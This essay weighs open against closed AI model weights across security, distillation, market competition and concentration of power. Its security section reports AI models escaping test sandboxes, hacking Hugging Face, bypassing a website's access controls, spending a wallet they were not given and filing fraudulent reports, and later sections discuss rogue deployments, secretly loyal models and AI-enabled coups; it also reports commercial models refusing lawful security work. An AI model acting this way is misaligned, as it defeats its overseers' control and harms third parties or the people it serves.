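Many companies think defenders would do better if everyone had strong models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It adds that open models would let many teams search for flaws at once and would avoid leaving everyone dependent on a few closed systems that could fail together. Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation signed the letter, although they already had privileged access to Mythos Preview as launch partners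 in Project Glasswing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on the company's website a few days later. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and he opposed banning them. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

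Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument, so that doesn't show which side is right. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

The disagreement predates these models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against assuming that software security's conclusions about publication apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can fix it and send the fix to everyone. In other fields, which side benefits more depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a defence exists and can spread.

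By those standards, the letter's argument is strongest for well-maintained software. A browser maker that uses an open model to find a flaw can fix it on hundreds of millions of computers within days. The argument is weaker for software that nobody updates and weakest for biology, because having more people look for weaknesses in the human immune system doesn't produce a cure. Amodei's biological example is therefore a better reason for keeping models closed than his more general doubt about defenders.

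Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model enables someone to do, but not how quickly hospitals install updates or governments make vaccines. Judging the balance also requires evidence about defenders, such as the counts of fixes above.

Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that commercial models regularly refuse lawful security work, such as reproducing an attack on a system with its owner's written permission. The firm says that running an open-weight model locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

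Anthropic's answer is to give vetted users access with fewer safeguards, and Mishcon de Reya favours something similar. This suits a security company that can apply in advance, but a small organisation that has never thought about AI access may discover during an attack, when it is too late to apply, that its model won't analyse the attacker's code.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model can, without waiting for open models to catch up. The theft may also stay secret. After an open release, defenders know which model attackers have and can study it, but a thief may be the only person outside the developer who has the stolen model.

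The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that hold model weights. It describes five levels of security, each designed for a more capable attacker than the last, with the highest intended to stop most operations by the best-equipped states. A company that can keep out ordinary criminals may still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

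A large model's file size can give its developer more time to detect a theft. An intruder could copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the copy would take about 75 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk.

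EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain. Mishcon de Reya argues that closed weights make attacks harder for less capable attackers but do little against anyone who can steal a model or pay to train one. That seems right, but stopping less capable attackers is still worthwhile because they are far more numerous.

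### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on a large number of the closed model's good answers. The developer can look for suspicious accounts and limit how fast they send requests. But it can't stop distillation altogether while selling useful answers, because those answers are the training material.

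In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, The Decoder reports. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the US government had considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation.

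The Decoder found some indirect support in Kimi K3's test results for the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. The model was close to the frontier on general tests but much weaker at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of answers collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit building. A model trained on those answers would have roughly Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses.

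A developer that focused on programming and ignored hacking could produce the same pattern without copying anyone. Open developers can also make their models better at hacking without a closed model's answers, as Z.AI did by having GLM-5.3 practise. Moonshot's training data and Anthropic's usage logs would be much better evidence, but both are private.

If The Decoder's explanation is correct, the filters kept the most dangerous skills out of the copy for a while, in addition to turning away individual criminals. However, none of Anthropic's safeguards would have come with the copied abilities, and when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

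Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not past it. The companies behind the Nvidia letter reply that distillation is an ordinary technique that developers also use to improve and evaluate their own models. They want targeted legal action against unlawful copying and oppose broad restrictions on the method. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds complaints about distillation awkward coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The firm thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim, but a contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it.

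### Harm from the developer's own models

Controls on customers don't help when the developer is the one running the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual refusals turned down. The models escaped the isolated test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied its program packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya reports that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible.

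The models' weights were private throughout. Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model because the commercial models they were using restricted the skills they needed.

OpenAI then began publishing reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, that had misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the new policy in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the total had reached 19 by 16 October. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

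In one June case that OpenAI classed as critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site had refused the model's request, and the model got around the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its written reasoning. A second model, which was grading the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Grades like these can make the behaviour more likely, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

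On 26 June, another model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model had found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that the money was effectively abandoned. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. The second change implies that the monitoring had gaps before. A closed developer can repair its systems this way, but only after it notices a problem, which took months in several of these cases.

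Anthropic has had similar problems. In July, according to the Anthropic page, it disclosed three cases in which a Claude model got from a test environment to the internet and accessed real systems. Earlier in the year, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

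The labs' internal models have become stronger since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

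The sources are anonymous and the test results are private, so outsiders can't judge how bad the failures were. But the incidents the companies have disclosed are of the same kind.

One proposal would keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop customers from misusing them, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before any customer was involved. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Delaying training deals with more of the danger than delaying release, because a model can misbehave as soon as its developer starts running it.

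### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders can study a closed one only as far as its developer allows. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, needs access to the weights. In principle, a developer could let approved researchers do this work on its own machines, but it would then decide who gets access and which experiments they may run.

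Vetted access can also reveal information that isn't in a model's weights. METR needed Anthropic's records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and examined data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

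METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR shared its main conclusions freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers.

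METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is much better than if the report hid them, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

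The access did reveal information unavailable to the public. Anthropic's published risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research but not yet doubling its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under two times and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

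METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Because METR is willing to publish such disagreements, it deserves more trust than a reviewer that only approves.

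Both reviews nevertheless depended on Anthropic's consent. A company with worse results could refuse a review or remove so much from it that nothing useful remained. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants the US Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. If legislators kept it confidential, they could examine the missing evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

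## Do open models make the AI market more competitive?

A closed developer decides who can buy its model and at what price. With an open-weight model, dozens of companies can sell access to the same model, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. This has made hosting very competitive, and it probably limits what closed developers can charge for all but their best models. Open models do much less to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing, whose suppliers often earn more when models are free.

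### How free weights push prices down

Any company with enough chips can become a host for an open-weight model, and it doesn't have to recover the cost of training.

If a model costs $0.20 in chips, electricity and staff for every million tokens it processes, a single seller could still charge $2.00, provided customers would pay it. If the weights are public, a second host can offer the same model for $1.50 and a third for $1.00, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the others until the price is not much above $0.20. Customers can switch easily because the new host runs the same model, and they may only need to change an address and account key in their software. Quality can vary a little because some hosts compress the model to save memory, and hosts also compete on speed and reliability.

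*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found roughly this pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from customers' programs to hundreds of models. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 was available through five channels at identical prices, which suggests Anthropic set the price for all of them. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

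The number of hosts grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, both of which sell access to open and closed models.)

Competition between hosts can't push prices below the cost of computing for long, and newer open models can be expensive to run. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz compared prices for a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens. The median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase for an open model that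 Mozilla recorded. Customers who object to such an increase can look for another host, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

Licences can weaken this competition. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to the model, so Moonshot can influence what they charge.

### What a buyer could save

A company doesn't have to give up closed models to benefit. Say it spends $100,000 a month on a closed model and moves 70% of the work to an open model at 30% of the price:

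| Monthly bill (invented) | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work that stays on the closed model | 30% × $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Work that moves to the open model | 70% × $100,000 × 30% | $21,000 |
| New total | | $51,000 |

The company now pays 51% of its old bill. The 30% price is realistic for some purchases. In its September 2026 report, Mozilla found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. But in its headline comparison, the best open model is three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and the same move would leave a bill of $72,000.

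These prices are per token, but the company pays for finished jobs. If the open model needs twice as many tokens to do the same work, 30% of the closed model's price per token becomes 60% per job. Switching also costs money. If rewriting and testing prompts takes $98,000 of engineers' time, the company needs two months of savings to recover it at 30% and three and a half months at 60%.

### Why buyers stayed with closed models

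Nagle and Yue asked why so few customers chose the cheaper open models. They combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, and the open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue.

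Some open models got far less use than closed models that scored lower and cost more. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming problems (52% against 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got orders of magnitude more use. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got between 63% and 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis.

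They then calculated what customers would save if everyone using a closed model switched whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70%. The same reduction across the whole market for API access, estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, would save $24.8 billion a year.

That is a lot to extrapolate from a marketplace that handled just under 1% of the market. Each comparison also assumes that buyers care only about price and one benchmark score. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and they describe the $24.8 billion partly as a measure of how much buyers value other things. A bank may want a supplier it can sue, for example, or may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model. Other buyers may not know that a better model exists, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. Nagle and Yue couldn't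 determine how much each reason mattered. Some of the savings were also available from cheaper closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite range.

Demirer and colleagues found similar loyalty in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By mid-2025 about half of the firms used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than splitting their work among models, so the 70% move in the example above would have been unusual.

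Mozilla's developer survey, run by SlashData in May 2026, points to practical obstacles to deploying open models. 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% had put open models into production, against 63% for closed models. Between small businesses and large enterprises, the production rate rose from 54% to 73% for closed models, but only from 53% to 57% for open ones. SlashData blames a lack of tools and support rather than of money or expertise, since large companies have both. Large companies may also prefer a contract with the model's developer. Mozilla notes that closed services come with security and health-privacy certifications, while 26% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models.

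### Has usage shifted since 2025?

Open models have gained a lot of ground on OpenRouter since then. On 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. That month eight of the ten most used models by token volume had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Other measurements vary with the date and with what they count:

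| Period | Measure | Open models' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| May to September 2025 | Revenue on OpenRouter | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Below 30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Published July 2026 | Usage | About a third | Mozilla |
| Published July 2026 | Revenue | 4% | Mozilla |
| Undated snapshot | Tokens from named models on OpenRouter | 69% | Tunguz |

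Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share grew until August 2025 and then declined for the rest of the year. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so its data probably overstate how readily ordinary companies switch. The data leave out people who run models on their own machines, but also large customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is some evidence from outside OpenRouter that hosting other companies' models has become a large business. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison is rough because the two figures are months apart in a fast-growing market.

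Open models can handle a large share of tokens and still account for a small share of revenue. If they handle 69% of tokens at 16% of the closed price, the price ratio Nagle and Yue found in 2025, they account for about 26% of revenue. At 85% of the closed price, as Tunguz's 15% discount implies, they would account for about 66%. Token counts alone are therefore a poor measure of how much business closed developers have lost. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year.

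Open models could also reduce closed developers' prices without taking many of their customers, because customers can threaten to leave. Patience (2026), in the AI business newsletter *Edition 15*, gives this as the main reason to expect open weights to limit closed developers' profits. In an economic model described in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, customers who gain little from better AI choose the cheap open model, while those who gain most keep paying for the premium one. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers.

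The evidence for this effect is weaker than the theory. Prices for the same level of ability have fallen sharply. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, and Demirer and colleagues found that prices fell roughly a thousandfold for models that led the field in 2023. But chips and software improved over the same period, and closed developers were competing with one another. Nagle and Yue found that prices within closed model families changed little during the summer of 2025, despite much cheaper open rivals. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed either, because they kept switching to better models.

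### Why chipmakers like free models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like petrol and cars. When one becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. Models and computing are complements, so a company that sells computing has a reason to want models to be free.

Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million tokens, of which $2 pays for computing and $3 goes to the developer. A customer who buys 20 million tokens spends $100, and the computing suppliers get $40. Then an equally good open model becomes available at $2 per million tokens, all of which pays for computing. If the customer keeps spending $100, they get 50 million tokens and the computing suppliers get the full $100. If the customer buys only 30 million tokens, the bill falls to $60, but the computing suppliers still get 50% more than before.

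How much more computing customers buy depends on how they respond to lower prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises a host's sales of a model by slightly more than 10%, so total spending stays about the same. But their estimate covers short-term price changes among hosts of the same model, and a permanent, market-wide fall could have a different effect. Chipmakers also sell to closed developers for training. If free models left those developers with much less money, they would buy fewer chips, which could offset some of the gain in chip sales.

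Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* applies this reasoning to the companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells the machines that hold them, and Microsoft sells products that models improve. Another newsletter, A Letter a Day, puts Nvidia's planned spending on open-weight models at $26 billion and describes it as a way to stop closed labs from taking money that could go to chips. These interests help explain why some of the industry's largest companies support giving models away. The letter also asks governments to expand startups' access to computing, which is a reasonable way to lower a barrier to competition and would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

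### Does openness in one layer leave the others concentrated?

In their 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not make the AI market more competitive. They grant that open models can be easier to inspect and build on. But someone who downloads one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider, and few companies have the data and computing power to train a competitive model from scratch. They argue that openness can even strengthen the largest companies, because outside developers who build on a company's free tools, such as PyTorch, which came from Meta, improve those tools without pay and learn to work in a way that suits the company's own systems.

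The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman examine each layer of the industry in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They find concentration within several layers and across them, because a company such as Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and sells applications. Entering the lower layers requires enormous spending before the first sale, and customers find it hard to leave a supplier once they have built their systems around it. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded its cloud services investigation, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market.

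This argument is compatible with the evidence on hosting, because 90 hosts can compete fiercely for customers while all buying chips from the same company. Competition reduces the hosts' profits but not the chipmaker's. If demand for chips exceeds supply, the chipmaker can raise its price, and every host has to pass the increase on.

Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, signed by 30 economists and other experts, predicts that open source AI will help new companies enter the market and challenge incumbents. Abhishek Nagaraj, one of the signatories, also wrote *Old Moats for New Models* with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Krieger. That paper predicts that generative AI will become concentrated because a few companies control the infrastructure and other assets that entrants need. These predictions seem opposed but are compatible, because free weights remove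 one barrier to entry, which immediately helps a startup selling an AI application but does little for a company trying to compete with Nvidia.

The economist Christian Catalini accepts that the money will flow to whoever controls the scarce parts, but he doesn't expect today's suppliers to keep that position. His August 2026 essay, *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, argues that shortages of chips and data centres are physical and visible, and that high prices attract investors who build more. In his view, scarcity may increase concentration in the short term, but it funds competitors in the long run. His argument is plausible for data centres, which many companies can build. It is less so for the most advanced chips, since a new manufacturer would need years and tens of billions of dollars to catch up with TSMC.

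Catalini's historical example also partly supports his opponents. In the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, but Standard Oil supplied most of its oil traffic and could send it by other lines. After a price war and a strike, the railroad sold its oil business to Standard Oil and ended up paying Standard Oil a rebate on every barrel, including those shipped by Standard Oil's rivals. As Catalini says, the company that owned the tracks did not control the market, but control passed to Standard Oil, which American courts broke up in 1911 for monopolising the oil trade.

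### Would anyone pay for the next frontier model?

A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model has to earn the money back before cheaper imitations arrive. If a lab spends $3 billion on a model and makes $500 million a month from it after running costs, and that profit drops to zero once a competitor matches the model, the lab needs a six-month lead to break even. A four-month lead would leave it $1 billion short.

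Many customers stay, however, so the lab still earns some profit. If it keeps half its monthly profit, it recovers the remaining $1 billion in four more months. The loyalty that Nagle and Yue describe costs customers money and weakens competition, but it also helps pay for the next model.

Competitive pressure from open models could become much greater. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that a frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, while bringing an open model up to the level of an older frontier model will cost around $5 million. In this scenario, closed models become luxury products for a minority of customers with the hardest work, who pay for frontier research, and open models do most routine coding, drafting and retrieval. These projections rest on assumed growth rates, and the $5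 million covers only the extra training, not the cost of developing the original open model.

Dean Ball of OpenAI has warned that a world dominated by open models could turn AI from a market product into a public good, which he called "full AI communism". Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, replies that commercial software has always been built on free software. This is a good argument about the tools around a model, but it doesn't fully answer Ball, because volunteers can write an operating system a piece at a time, while one organisation has to pay for a frontier training run before anyone knows how well it will turn out. If open developers also train on closed models' answers, as some American labs allege, then Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is right that closed labs are paying many of their competitors' costs.

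Catalini argues that free models will redirect investment rather than stop it. Once last year's best models are cheap, chipmakers, governments and companies with valuable data have their own reasons to pay for better ones. He expects closed labs to concentrate on fields where a small lead is worth a great deal, such as hacking and medicine. His essay summarises *Some Simple Economics of Open versus Closed AI*, a longer article that an investment firm published the same month. His conclusion also suits the firm, because investors in AI applications profit when models are cheap.

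An independent economic model suggests that open release may not pay for itself. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose by opening a model. In their analysis, developers choose how open to be, and companies that build applications then choose which model to adopt. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer. Developers must therefore be counting on later benefits, which may or may not come in the next few years. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) goes further, arguing that open releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves at any company now making them.

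Competition from open models has so far shown little sign of stopping frontier research. Leading labs have kept releasing stronger models while open models have stayed a few months behind, and Tunguz credits competition with pushing OpenAI to halve its cost of running models. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, predicted in June 2026 that the frontier labs would end up as a small group of very profitable companies, like today's cloud providers. Open models would create more value in total, but many more companies would share it.

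The more immediate danger may be that developers stop releasing open models. Competition between hosts depends on someone regularly publishing a model worth hosting. If three or four developers decided they could no longer afford to release new models openly, the existing weights would remain available, but within a year or so they would be too far behind new closed models to hold down their prices.

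### Can closed developers shut out competitors?

OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using the outputs of their closed models to train competing ones. These terms protect the developers from copying, but a company that builds its business on one of these models would breach its contract if it later trained a replacement on the outputs. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows users to train other models on R1's outputs.

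Developers can also refuse access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself for breaking its terms. Refusing to supply a direct competitor is common in many industries and often legal. But closed developers increasingly sell coding, legal and financial products of their own, so more of their customers are also competitors. Catalini expects this to drive customers to open weights, which a supplier can't switch off.

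Bundling, or selling products together, can exclude competitors even if the seller never refuses to deal with anyone. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over how it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. It brought the case under consumer law, but bundling also creates a competitive problem, because a customer who has already paid for one assistant has less reason to buy another, even a better or cheaper one.

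Competition authorities have mostly issued warnings so far. In 2024 the UK's authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that these companies could restrict access to computing and data, or use their power in existing markets to steer customers' choice of AI. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The deals required the AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and for other companies to obtain computing and skilled workers, but did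 not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes a repeat of the internet's history, in which large companies grew on open standards and then built closed services on top of them. This seems most likely to happen again with access to customers. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into a Meta policy that stopped other companies from offering general AI assistants through WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. Free weights could not have helped a competitor get around the policy, because it applied to assistants running on either open or closed models.

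## Does openness keep power from concentrating in a few labs and states?

Political power over AI is the ability to use the most advanced systems without anyone being able to intervene, and to deny those systems to others. It differs from market power, since a government can gain enormous power from a model that nobody buys, while dominating AI sales need not give a company any power over a government. Open weights make it hard to deny people a fairly capable model, but they do much less to restrain someone who has a better model and the chips to run it at scale.

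### Bostrom's trade-off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the basic trade-off in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before the current argument about weights began. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and he asked how it would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

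Openness is attractive politically because it could spread power among more developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the frontier and one group is less likely to keep all the benefits. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

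The drawback is that openness makes the race between developers closer. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a ten-month lead can do the work and still finish four months ahead, but one with a four-month lead would finish two months behind a competitor that skipped it. A small lead also makes it harder to adopt safety measures that make a system less useful, such as ones that make it run a hundred times slower. And with many developers near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

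Bostrom also found a case in which openness helps a small group take control. If chips are plentiful and only one last idea is missing, the group can read everyone else's work in an open world and add that idea. In a closed world, it would have to make every earlier discovery itself, which favours large organisations. If chips are scarce instead, openness favours whoever can afford them, mostly existing governments and rich companies.

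Chips look like the scarce input to frontier AI in 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think their country is about two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. Published methods have helped Chinese labs stay close, but they haven't made up for that shortage of computing power.

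Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about science and code does good in the near term but probably increases existential risk if it continues until superintelligence arrives. A developer could start open and close later, but then nobody could rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness. He favoured sharing safety techniques at every stage and was generally positive about developers disclosing their goals and how they govern themselves.

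Bostrom's argument about pausing applies only partly to open weights. The leading closed lab's nearest competitors are usually other closed labs, so if it paused for six months, it would lose its lead to them first. Most open-weight releases also leave out the training code and data. Still, many developers publish their methods along with the weights, which is openness in Bostrom's sense and does make the race closer. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, credits Chinese labs with training advances that the whole industry now uses.

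### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

A long lead gives a developer time for safety work, but it also gives a few people capabilities nobody else has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such a lead to take over a country, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

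Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike. AI that does their jobs removes this check. A head of state could press for military systems that obey him personally, perhaps during a war, when there is less time to object. Coups have needed few people, provided the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson and colleagues cite cases in which 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president, 60 overthrew Dahomey's, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

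Once AI systems do most of a lab's research, its chief executive could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, with no employee involved. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually one of them would build it into systems for the army. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Auditors might miss a sophisticated version, especially if the lab's AI were much better than theirs.

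A few executives or officials with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also seize power without first getting loyal AI into the army. They could take control of existing military robots, or secretly design and build their own. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the strongest models to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and companies will withhold their most dangerous models from the public. Inside a lab, employees could lose access as AI takes over their work.

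They don't estimate how likely a coup is, and the scenario requires much more capable AI than existed when they wrote. Some of its conditions are now closer to being met. The strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are private, and AI does a growing share of both companies' research.

Their remedies include audits for secret loyalties, limits on how many military AI systems one person may direct, and buying those systems from several suppliers. They also want labs to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They don't recommend publishing weights, which would let anyone who downloads a model remove its guardrails. They want labs to stop anyone, including the labs' own executives, from getting a model without guardrails. A controlled service for courts, legislatures and rival agencies would fit their argument better than open weights, provided the lab couldn't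 switch it off at will.

### Would a model four months behind be enough?

A four-month lag matters more the faster AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at the earlier pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

| Pace of progress | What a four-month lag is worth at the old pace |
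|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 months |
| Twice as fast, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 | 8 months |
| Nine times as fast, the automated-research scenario | 36 months |

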